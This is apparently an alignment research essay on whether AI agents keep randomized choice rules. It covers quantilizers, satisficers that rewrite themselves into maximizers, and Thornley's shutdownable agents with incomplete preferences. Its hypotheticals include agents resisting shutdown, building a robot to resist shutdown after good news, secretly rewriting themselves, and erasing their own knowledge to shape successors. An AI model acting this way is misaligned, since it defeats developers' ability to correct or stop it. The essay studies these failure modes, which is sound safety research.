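The seed must be long enough to stay secret. A seed of ten binary digits has 1,024 possible values, and the opponent can rule out about half of the remaining values after watching each round. After about ten rounds, the opponent will probably know the seed or have only a few possibilities left. Once the opponent knows the seed, they can win every round. An opponent who copies the agent's entire memory gets the seed immediately, so the agent does better against that opponent by tossing a physical coin after the copying.

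Conversely, true chance is useless if the predictor learns the result in time. In one variant in *Dicing with death*, Death can foresee the coin toss but not how the traveler's indecision will end. Travelers who toss the coin die, and half of the undecided ones survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* makes the related point that statistical inferences from a representative sample may be reliable even if no chance process selected the sample.

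An agent that randomizes only because of predictors could therefore replace its lottery with a deterministic rule and a secret seed.

### A driver who forgets

Forgetting can make randomness valuable even without an opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a driver planning the way home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart and won't remember having passed one, so a fixed rule must do the same thing at both. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1.

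Now suppose the driver makes a fresh random draw at each exit and continues with probability *p*. The driver gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². The expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

A fair coin yields 1.25. The best value of *p* is 2/3, which yields 4/3.

A single draw in the bar would not help, because it would only choose between two fixed rules worth 0 and 1. The gain comes from applying the same random rule twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result they credit to Isbell (1957), that if an agent never faces two choices it can't tell apart in the same course of events, some fixed rule does at least as well as any random one. Icard makes the broader claim that a randomizing device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even if it is otherwise ideal. Isbell interpreted the forgetful agent as an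 organization whose members act on the same instructions, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a program that can't communicate.

The driver may want to change the plan at an exit. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on arriving at an exit it is reasonable to think it is the first with probability 0.6. If the driver now chooses a new *p* for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

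0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. The driver's preferences are the same and no surprising information has arrived, yet the best probability of continuing has halved. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues for setting up the problem so that no two decisions on the same path look identical to the agent, which removes the paradox.

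The conflict also disappears if the driver reconsiders only the present exit and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Continuing past the first exit is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing past the second is worth 1. The average value of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is worth the same, 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to change the rule or, as in matching pennies, to obey a particular draw.

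Randomizing helps here only because the driver lacks memory. A driver who could leave a note on the dashboard after the first exit would get home every time and receive 4. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such devices by assumption, but an agent that can modify itself might add the one bit of memory it needs. This would raise its expected payoff by 8/3, and it would no longer need to randomize. A pseudo-random generator can't replace chance for the driver. If its internal state changes with each draw, that state already records how many exits the driver has passed, and if it doesn't change, the generator produces the same output at both exits.

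### Whether the agent keeps the designer's lottery

Neither prediction nor forgetting gives the agent a reason to use the particular lottery its designer wants. In the hundred-plan example, the quantilizer draws evenly from plans 91 to 100. Suppose a saboteur knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of the draw, and can reduce the value of one plan to zero. The saboteur will choose plan 100, reducing the lottery's expected utility from 95.5 to 85.5.

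The agent can do better by drawing from plans 87 to 100, with each plan's probability inversely proportional to its utility. Plan 100 has a probability of about 6.7% and plan 87 about 7.7%. Whichever of these plans the saboteur blocks, the agent's expected utility falls by about 6.7 units, to 86.7. But if the saboteur can take only half a unit from one plan, the agent should choose plan 100 every time and get 99.5.

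The best lottery depends on what the saboteur can do, not on the designer's base distribution or leniency. It may give a high probability to a plan that the designer considers dangerous, because that plan makes the saboteur's job harder. Likewise, the driver's best probability of continuing depends on the payoffs at the exits. If getting home is worth 10 instead of 4, it falls from 2/3 to 5/9.

The designer was concerned about hidden costs, which don't depend on the agent's rule for choosing. Being unpredictable therefore doesn't help the agent against them, unless it treats what it doesn't know as if an opponent had chosen it.

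## Satisficers: why being content with many options does not preserve the rule

A satisficer lacks the usual motive for removing a random draw. In the hundred-plan example, a satisficer with a threshold of 91 accepts an even lottery over plans 91 to 100. The lottery is worth 95.5, and the satisficer doesn't treat the 4.5 units it could gain by taking plan 100 as a reason to act. But it also accepts many changes to itself, including ones that remove the draw, so its lack of motive doesn't guarantee that the random rule will survive.

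### Armstrong's argument

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong made the best-known case against satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example is an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If the agent can rewrite itself, the argument runs as follows:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in place as with an otherwise identical satisficer.
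2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, a maximizer in its place would reach the threshold too, because it could carry out the same plan or a better one.
3. Becoming a maximizer is therefore itself a plan that reaches the threshold.
4. If the original plan is complicated and the agent is already good at improving itself, the rewrite may be the easier way to meet the standard.

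Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless programmers find an exceedingly good way to ban such rewrites. He allows one exception to the opening premise, for cases where other agents might punish the agent for being a maximizer. A reader suggested another exception, because a satisficer can turn down risky gambles that a maximizer would take. Armstrong replied that this caution makes it worse at maximizing expected utility. The reply is correct, since the premise is only about averages.

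The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. A threshold of 91 is a pass-or-fail test, and the agent passes it by keeping the lottery, becoming a maximizer, or rewriting itself to always take plan 91. Another reader asked why a satisficer whose expected utility was already high enough wouldn't be content to stay one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer is sure to meet the standard while staying a satisficer might not, and that an agent content just to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. The second part of this answer is weak, because remaining a satisficer passes the test only if the agent expects to act. It is worth 95.5 today if the agent expects to draw one of plans 91 to 100 tomorrow, but it fails if the agent expects to do nothing.

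The claim about simplicity could supply the missing preference, but only for an agent that takes the easiest acceptable plan, and only on some tasks. Rewriting itself first might save such an agent a lot of effort on a long and difficult project, but it saves none when the agent only has to name one of a hundred plans.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats self-modification as reasonable only when it strictly increases value, since otherwise the effort brings no improvement. For a satisficer, the effect of this requirement depends on what counts as value. If value means expected utility, going from 95.5 to 100 is an increase, and the agent may remove its random draw. If value means only passing or failing the threshold, the agent must keep the draw as long as it can pass while using it, because removing it would not increase value.

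### Sally the Satisficer

Sometimes a satisficer can't meet its threshold without changing. BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's essay, showed this with a story about Sally the Satisficer, who has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The show starts with a coin toss. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

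Before the toss, Sally considers what she will do if she wins. As a satisficer, she will take the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold. Her expected utility is then ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

A random rule doesn't save her. Suppose that after winning, Sally draws evenly between the two prizes, both of which are acceptable to her.

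| Sally's rule after winning | Average prize after winning | Expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first acceptable prize | 9 | 8.5 |
| Draw evenly between acceptable prizes | 9.5 | 8.75 |
| Take the best prize | 10 | 9 |

If Sally waits for the better prize with probability *p*, her expected utility is 8.5 + *p*/2, which reaches 9 only when *p* = 1. Her own standard therefore requires her to remove all the randomness. Hibbard's requirement wouldn't stop her, because this rewrite takes her from failing that standard to meeting it.

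The conflict arises because Sally applies the same threshold of 9 paperclips at every decision. She gets 8 if she loses the toss, so she must get 10 if she wins to average 9, but once she has won, 9 is enough for her. The example is extreme because 9 is the highest expected utility the game offers. With a threshold of 8.75, Sally could keep the even draw. A designer can therefore make such conflicts rarer by setting the threshold well below the best the agent can do, although this requires some idea of what that best is.

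Sally could also avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy at the start and sticking to it, as updateless decision theory recommends. An updateless agent follows the strategy that looked best before it observed anything, so an updateless Sally would wait for the 10 paperclips. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations, and that one with limited foresight might become a maximizer in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. Another commenter pointed out that an updateless satisficer is still closer to the original design than a maximizer is. When several strategies clear the threshold, it can keep using its old way of picking among them.

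### Putting the threshold inside the utility function

Sally gets more utility from ten paperclips than from nine, but she is content with nine. One of Armstrong's readers objected that this is a poor model of satisficing, because satisfaction should be part of the utility function. If nine paperclips are enough, a tenth should add nothing. With her utility capped at 9, Sally gets 8 if she loses and 9 if she wins, whichever prize she takes. Every rule is then worth 8.5 to her, so she has no reason to rewrite herself.

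A cap also fixes an odd feature of thresholds on expected utility. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten paperclips. An agent that wants an expected utility of at least 9 will accept this gamble, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If the agent instead caps the utility of each outcome at 9, the gamble is worth almost nothing to it.

Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximizer, whereas his own kind of satisficer tends to become one. The reader agreed, and they concluded that their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

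Like the pink-car AI, an agent with a capped utility will keep working to make success more certain. Armstrong's capped-utility paperclip agent, for example, would obsessively count the paperclips it already has. According to Arbital, an agent will use all the energy it can reach if it could always expect a slightly better outcome by using one more unit.

The agent has the same incentive to remove a random draw. Suppose ten plans can each reach a cap of 91, with probabilities of 0.990, 0.991 and so on up to 0.999, and yield nothing if they fail. The most reliable plan has an expected value of about 90.9, and an even draw over all ten has an expected value of about 90.5. The cap reduces the incentive to remove the draw from 4.5 units to 0.4 but does not eliminate it.

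### Picking, choosing and drawing lots

Without a cap, a satisficer can be indifferent between a draw and a fixed choice. But the threshold doesn't select among acceptable options, so the agent needs some sort of tie-breaker, as Armstrong writes in the comments on his essay. A maximizer needs one only when options are exactly tied, which another commenter expected to be rare in the real world, while a satisficer needs one almost every time it acts. Any safety from randomness must therefore come from the tie-breaker, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to keep one tie-breaker over another.

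The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser studied this kind of situation in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they say that a person chooses when they take an option because they prefer it, and picks when they are indifferent and no reason favors one option over another, as when taking one of many identical cans from a shelf. Sunstein adds that picking is easier and simpler.

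A satisficer doesn't quite fit this description, because its utility function ranks plan 100 above plan 91. It could use that ranking to decide between them but doesn't. This makes its picking fragile, since a small change to the program, such as sorting the acceptable plans by utility and taking the top one, turns picking into choosing and still meets the threshold.

Picking is different from drawing lots. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four things a person can do when reasons fail to single out an option: pick, randomize, defer or judge. He thinks each may be appropriate in different circumstances. A satisficer that has run out of reasons could therefore flip a coin, but it could also take whatever comes first or ask someone else. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, reports that philosophers who accept random choice in such cases usually regard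 it as only one of many equally good methods. Shao disagrees, arguing that using a random device has a special psychological benefit. An artificial agent may not share that benefit.

Even a lottery involves some picking, because someone has to decide which option goes with which outcome of the randomizing device, as Jon Elster points out in his Tanner Lectures. Another lottery could make that decision, but at some stage a person has to pick. This is usually harmless, since a fair draw gives every plan the same chance however the agent numbers them. But a satisficer that can predict its own random number generator could assign plan 100 to the number about to come up. The threshold allows this, because plan 100 is acceptable.

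### How the tie-breaker applies to rewrites

The agent also needs a tie-breaker for rewrites of its program, since many of them meet the threshold. If it keeps its current program unless that program fails the threshold, the random draw will last until the agent faces a case like Sally's. But the designer has to add this preference for keeping the current program.

If the agent instead picks at random among acceptable rewrites, it will probably eventually pick one that turns it into a maximizer. Armstrong explains the asymmetry between satisficers and maximizers in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017). Whenever a maximizer prefers one policy to another, the preferred policy does at least as well by the satisficer's threshold, so a satisficer can always accept maximizing. A maximizer can't accept satisficing in the same way, because it would lose expected utility. Suppose a satisficer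 has a 1% chance of turning itself into a maximizer each time it considers a rewrite. The chance that it is still a satisficer is about 37% after it has considered 100 rewrites and less than 1% after 500.

An agent that uses a threshold can also accept successors that are much worse than a maximizer by the agent's own measure. To adapt an example from Tětek and colleagues, suppose an agent accepts anything within 0.01 of the best, has a discount factor of 0.9 and has a 0.001 chance of seeing a certain signal at the first step. A successor might behave perfectly without the signal but score zero forever after seeing it. If the signal appeared, the successor would lose 9 units, the most that can be lost from the next step on. But the expected loss is only 0.009, which is within the 0.01 threshold, so the agent can accept this successor.

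### A satisficer with a ceiling

If any option meets a minimum standard, maximizing does too. Armstrong therefore tried adding an upper limit in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017). His doubly bounded satisficer aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. In general, it won't turn itself into a maximizer of its utility function, because that could push its expected utility above the upper limit. But if it faces no uncertainty, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, which scores 1 for any utility within the limits and 0 for any outside them.

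Whether the agent can choose at random depends on where the band lies. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes one as its utility. Choosing at random yields 1/2 on average, and always taking the higher number yields 2/3. Random choice is therefore acceptable if the band is a narrow strip around 1/2, but if the strip is around 2/3, the agent has to take the higher number almost every time. Even with a band around 1/2, the agent has no reason to randomize, because always taking the first number also yields 1/2 on average.

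Some bands allow a partly random policy. Armstrong considers an agent that takes the higher number when both are above 1/2 and chooses at random otherwise. Its expected utility is

1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48.

Armstrong's figure is 19/48, because he uses 1/3 instead of 5/6 for the case where both numbers are above 1/2. He notes that maximizing a natural utility function would not produce this policy.

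*Agents that don't become maximisers* gives a case where an agent has to randomize unless its choices are circular. Three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, selected at random, will be removed, and the agent will choose between the other two. Before the removal, a policy of choosing at random is acceptable, since it yields 5 on average. No consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average in the acceptable range. An agent that always takes the higher action averages 8.33, and one that takes 5 whenever it can and otherwise 10 averages 6.67. The only fixed policies that work are circular, such as taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0.

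Once the agent knows which action is gone, it should behave differently. If 5 is still available, an even draw between the two remaining actions would have an expected value of 2.5 or 7.5, both outside the band, so the agent should take 5. If only 0 and 10 remain, neither is acceptable by itself, and the agent needs a lottery that selects 10 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It then strictly prefers randomizing to taking either action outright, even though nobody is predicting its behavior and its memory is intact. The preference disappears once the lottery is resolved, because both results lie outside the band.

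Small changes to the numbers can make the agent rewrite itself. Suppose the actions yield 0, 4 and 11. If the action yielding 11 is removed, the agent has no acceptable choice, because it can get at most 4. Before the removal, however, only the average over the three cases matters, so the agent has a reason to install a policy that covers all of them. Random choice in every case would yield 5 on average, but so would a circular fixed policy. Armstrong says that an agent that can't rewrite itself in time might erase its knowledge of what the actions are worth, so that its successor would be inclined to choose at random. In a comment, he calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn into something else very quickly.

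The ceiling doesn't provide the protection that the designer wanted randomness to give. Suppose the agent in the hundred-plan example aims for an expected utility between 90 and 96. An even draw from plans 91 to 100 is acceptable, with an expected utility of 95.5. Taking plan 100 with probability 0.95 and plan 1 with probability 0.05 is also acceptable, at 95.05. If plan 100 does 50 units of hidden harm, the expected harm is 5 units under the even draw and 47.5 under the other lottery. Armstrong recognized that the agent can follow an extreme policy and mix in some deliberate inefficiency, so he considers the design no real improvement on an ordinary satisficer.

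*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a related design that can track several quantities at once. The agent has a target range for the expected total of each quantity, which it adjusts as events unfold. This would solve Sally's problem. A target of exactly 9 before the toss would become 8 after a loss and 10 after a win, so she would turn down the first prize without having to rewrite herself.

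With a single quantity, the agent can propose any action and, if necessary, mix it with another that brings the average back into range. For example, if the range is 94 to 96 and the agent proposes plan 100, it might mix in plan 90, taking plan 100 with probability 0.6, the highest that keeps the average at or below 96. If it proposes plan 95, it takes that plan with certainty. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing at random among adequate actions as a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But their algorithm keeps the expected total in range however the agent selects its proposals, so a version that always proposed plan 95 would also meet the target.

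## Options the agent cannot rank: random choice under incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank its acceptable options, whereas a satisficer ranks them but doesn't use the ranking. Orthodox decision theory rules out such incompleteness because, as Lederman (2023) explains in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, it assumes that an agent comparing two outcomes or lotteries either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If preferences can be incomplete, neither is true of some pairs. When an agent chooses at random between two options it can't rank, replacing the random choice with a fixed one may then not give it anything it prefers.

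### Gaps and ties

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an ice cream customer who prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. No single utility function fits these attitudes, because pistachio would need the same score as each mint, and the two mints would then have equal scores.

The customer has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint, meaning a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. Any improvement to one option ends indifference, so a traveler who is exactly indifferent between two flights will take whichever one becomes a dollar cheaper.

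Lederman notes that the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions. In the simplest version, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose the first of two functions assigns 1 to option A and 0 to option B, and the second does the reverse. If A's value on the first function rises to 1.001, the agent still prefers neither option, because B is still better on the second.

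A small penalty for choosing at random would break a tie between two options, but it does not resolve a gap. If running a random number generator lowers both scores by 0.001, an even draw between A and B is worth (0.499, 0.499). Neither A nor B beats this on both scores, so the agent has no preference between keeping the draw and removing it.

An agent with a gap in its preferences does not have to choose at random. But Thornley defines the terms so that an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. He contrasts this with theories in which an agent that lacks a preference sticks with what it already has.

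### Thornley's proposal for agents that allow shutdown

Thornley wants to use gaps to solve the shutdown problem. His earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), describes the task as creating agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Complete preferences make this hard. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any improvement to the long life gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

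Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. An agent that cares about paperclips would prefer ten paperclips to nine if both lives lasted two steps, but would have no preference between one paperclip in a one-step life and a thousand in a two-step life. To train such an agent, designers would reward it less for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Like the driver who forgets the exits, the agent then gets the most reward by choosing lengths at random. Simple simulated agents have learned to do this.

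Outside training, an agent should not toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't, because it will think that every length of time before shutdown has some chance of occurring whatever it does. Its choices will therefore be between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities. He also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options it has no preference between. For example, a customer with no favorite flavor wouldn't bribe the seller to bias a wheel that selects the flavor.

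In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of running for a second step, when it would make two more. Resisting shutdown uses up the first paperclip but raises the chance of a second step to 90%. The expected totals are 1.2 paperclips for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. Thornley's agent compares the totals separately for each number of steps. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so it always allows shutdown. This result depends on resistance using up something the agent values, which Thornley thinks it almost always will.

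Under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how its actions change the probability of each trajectory length. Thornley points out that its preferences are then complete over all the options it will face in deployment. His proposal therefore needs the preferential gap to last but doesn't need the agent to keep choosing at random.

### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has an incentive to close them. They model the agent as two subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade. A simplified version of their argument uses two trades, one of which will be offered, with equal probability. The first is worth +3 to one subagent and −1 to the other, and the second is worth −1 and +3. These are the average results of each policy:

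| Policy | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both trades | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only the first | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Once a trade is offered, one subagent will veto it. But both do better if they agree to accept either trade before they know which one is coming. Soares gives a more extreme example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, where each trade gains one party $1,000,000 and costs the other $1. He says that smart participants who value resources will agree to accept whichever trade comes.

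The agreement narrows the range of possible exchange rates between the subagents' utilities. Suppose the combined agent gives the first subagent's utility a weight of *w* and the second's 1 − *w*. It gains from the first trade if 3*w* > 1 − *w*, so *w* must be above 1/4, and from the second if *w* is below 3/4. Many exchange rates are still possible, so much of the gap remains. If the trades are instead worth +3 and −2, both subagents still gain from an agreement, but *w* must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With +3 and −2.9, it must lie between about 0.49 and 0.51. As the subagents make more of these agreements, they come closer to acting on a single utility function.

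The odds of each trade being offered matter too. If the first trade has a 90% chance of being offered, accepting both is worth +2.6 to the first subagent and −0.6 to the second, which will refuse. They can still agree to always accept the second trade and to accept the first with probability 0.2, which is worth +0.44 to the first subagent and +0.12 to the second.

Wentworth and Lorell use a similar random contract in an example about pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy stays as likely as before, while pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less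 likely. The random draw happens once, when they sign the contract, and their preferences are fixed afterward.

The pizza example has the same structure as the ice cream example. The agent prefers one of two options to the other but can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to rewrite itself until it maximizes a utility function. They present this as a core idea that still needs rigorous treatment, and they list several weaknesses. For example, the subagents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, and they must share the same beliefs about which offers are coming.

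### Petersen's rule: choosing whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) rejects the premise about how the agent chooses. Wentworth and Lorell's agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the next offer, and doesn't consider where that offer might lead. Suppose it holds plain mint and can swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for mint with chips. It refuses the first swap and keeps plain mint. Petersen's agent looks ahead, sees that it could get mint with chips, which it prefers to plain mint, and rules out keeping plain mint. It can then stop at pistachio or go on to mint with chips without having to rank the two.

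Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adapts one from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that is worse than some other option, then discards any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this to whole plans and also forbids the agent from picking a plan that is worse than an acceptable plan it had earlier.

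This addition matters when a series of swaps could leave the agent worse off. Suppose the customer starts with mint with chips and can swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint. Someone who tosses a fair coin at each offer has a one-in-four chance of ending with plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. Petersen's agent may take the pistachio but will then refuse the plain mint. He proves that an agent following his rule never carries out a plan if it preferred another available plan, even under uncertainty.

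In the comments on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in them close immediately instead of gradually. He worried that an agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that the rule was never meant to prevent this by itself, since Thornley's proposal puts further conditions on the agent. He compared the agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule walks toward the hay, an observer can predict what it will eat, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water.

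Petersen is right that carrying out a plan doesn't create a preference, and Wentworth is right that the agent makes its random choice only once. A single draw over whole plans could be enough for a designer who wants no flawed plan to be certain to be chosen, but it would not be enough for one who wants a new draw at every decision.

Choices the agent didn't foresee can narrow its options further, an effect Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose the customer has already given up mint with chips for pistachio and is then unexpectedly offered plain mint. The rule still makes them refuse it, although they can't rank it against pistachio. But Petersen proves that if outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can rank outcomes within each group but not across groups, at least one outcome from each group always stays open to arbitrary choice.

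His rule also handles the two trades without a contract. The agent rules out vetoing both because accepting both is better for each subagent. It can't rank the other three policies, so it may pick any of them without fixing an exchange rate in advance. But picking among those three with equal probability gives each subagent an average of +2/3, while accepting both gives each +1. If the agent values lotteries by their average scores, it will prefer to replace the random choice with a fixed policy of accepting both, even though it can't rank that policy against either of the other two.

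### Whether an average gain is a gain

Thornley can resist this last step because he expects competent agents to satisfy Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, under which an agent can prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Accepting both trades leads to either (+3, −1) or (−1, +3). The agent doesn't prefer either of these to (0, 0), the result of vetoing, so it doesn't prefer the agreement to the veto and has no reason to sign. For the same reason, it doesn't prefer accepting both to the even draw.

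To answer the pizza argument, Thornley relies on resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Negative Dominance isn't enough here, because the contract shifts some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, which both subagents prefer. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it lets past events affect which option an agent prefers now. Thornley replies that a designer only needs resolute choice to be possible, and it clearly is.

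In their replies, Petersen and Thornley both reject the premise that an agent with incomplete preferences must keep what it has until it is offered something better. Thornley also uses Negative Dominance to reject the premise that a gain for each subagent on average is a gain for the agent.

Negative Dominance creates a different problem for stability. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Independence is the axiom that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds. Thornley accepts that his agents violate Independence and that this can give them a reason to modify themselves or bind their future choices.

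He gives an example in which an agent earns $1 for its user at each of the first two steps and then receives news. If the news is bad, it will run for a third step and earn nothing more. If the news is good, a third step would earn $3, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut the agent down first. Before the news arrives, the agent could build a robot that would resist shutdown after good news, cutting that chance to 20%. Two-step lives would still earn $2, but the average for three-step lives would rise from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them would follow good news. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, although after hearing good news it would not itself pay to resist.

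In this example, the robot is worth building only if it takes less than about 42 cents from the first step's earnings, so the agent doesn't build one that takes $1. Thornley argues more generally that such commitments will be difficult and use up resources. His agents would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which would probably be one that people could easily notice and stop. These expectations are reasonable, but they depend on the agent's circumstances. An agent that could secretly rewrite itself at almost no loss would have less reason not to.

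### What the agent keeps

An agent that chooses between whole plans can keep the gap in its preferences, because it can collect the gains in Wentworth and Lorell's examples without learning to rank pistachio against mint. Wentworth himself argues in *What's hard about the shutdown problem* (2023) that the behavior people want from a shutdownable agent implies a gap in the preferences its choices reveal. Thornley agrees and expects that designers can overcome the remaining obstacles.

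The random draw is less secure. An agent with a preferential gap between pistachio and mint could rewrite itself to take pistachio every time, and this would be no worse by its own standards. Its rule of choosing at random is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, like the satisficer's. Thornley assumes that the agent won't use resources to shift probability between such options, which gives the draw some protection. The agent would refuse a rewrite that used any resources and only changed the odds from 50–50 to 99–1. But the assumption covers only changes that leave each option some chance, and it wouldn't lead an agent that started with 99–1 to restore an even draw.

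To protect the draw over plans 91 to 100 in this way, a designer would also have to give up the ranking among them. The agent would need to prefer each of the ten to the other ninety plans and have gaps between the ten. If it then found a slightly better version of plan 91, Petersen's rule would remove the original from the acceptable set but keep the other nine.

Developers could still remove the gap in the agent's preferences, even if the agent has no reason to remove it itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that agents trained on Thornley's proposal perform much worse than ordinary ones when a longer life would let them do more. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. Thornley's agent randomizes between the short game and the long one, no matter how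 many coins the long game offers. It doesn't count the missing coins as a loss, because it has no preference between lives of different lengths, but its developers do, and they can retrain it.

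## Worst-case uncertainty as a reason to randomize

An agent with a preferential gap has no reason to remove a random draw and little reason to keep one. It gains a reason to keep the draw if it ranks lotteries by their worst case. Suppose again that option A scores 1 on one utility function and 0 on another, while option B scores 0 and 1. If the agent judges each choice by the lower of its two expected scores, it values A and B at 0 and an even draw between them at 0.5, so it strictly prefers the draw.

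This rule, maximin, chooses the option or lottery whose worst case is best. The worst case here is the lowest expected utility under any of the utility functions, not the worst result the draw could produce. A quantilizer faces a similar problem when its options may have hidden costs. If it plans for the worst way those costs could be distributed among the options, it can prefer the lottery to any single option.

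### Taylor's guarantee and optimality theorem

Carey writes *U(a)* for the explicit reward of an option *a*, which the agent's utility function records, and *I(a)* for the implicit reward, which the function omits. The true performance is *U\*(a)* = *U(a)* + *I(a)*, and a hidden cost is a negative *I(a)*. The agent doesn't know *I*. It knows only the base distribution *D*, which comes from human demonstrations, and a number *k* such that the average of *I* under *D* is at least −*k*. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in the demonstrations. The agent looks for the lottery *S* that achieves

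max over *S* of min over *I* of E*ₛ*[*U(a)* + *I(a)*],

where the minimum covers every *I* that satisfies the bound. The worst *I* can depend on the probabilities in *S* but not on the result of the draw.

Suppose first that *I* is never positive, so that the function omits only costs. A quantilizer takes no option more than 1/*q* times as often as *D* does, so it runs into each hidden cost at most 1/*q* times as often. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most *k/q*, and its true performance is at least

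E[*U*] − *k/q*,

with the average taken over the quantilizer's own lottery. This is Taylor's guarantee.

Her optimality theorem shows that no other rule has a better guarantee. Any lottery *S* has an option *a* whose probability it raises most relative to *D*, by a factor of 1/*q*. In the worst case, the whole hidden cost comes from *a*, where it amounts to *k/D(a)*. Since *S* chooses *a* with probability *D(a)/q*, its expected cost is *k/q*. The quantilizer with leniency *q* has no higher a worst-case expected cost, and it has at least as much expected utility, because it gives the highest-ranked options as much probability as the ratio allows before it moves down the ranking.

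If *S* can select an option that has probability zero under *D*, the bound does not limit the loss from that option, so the possible loss is infinite. Carey adds that when options form a continuum, every option has probability zero under *D*, so no fixed choice has any guarantee.

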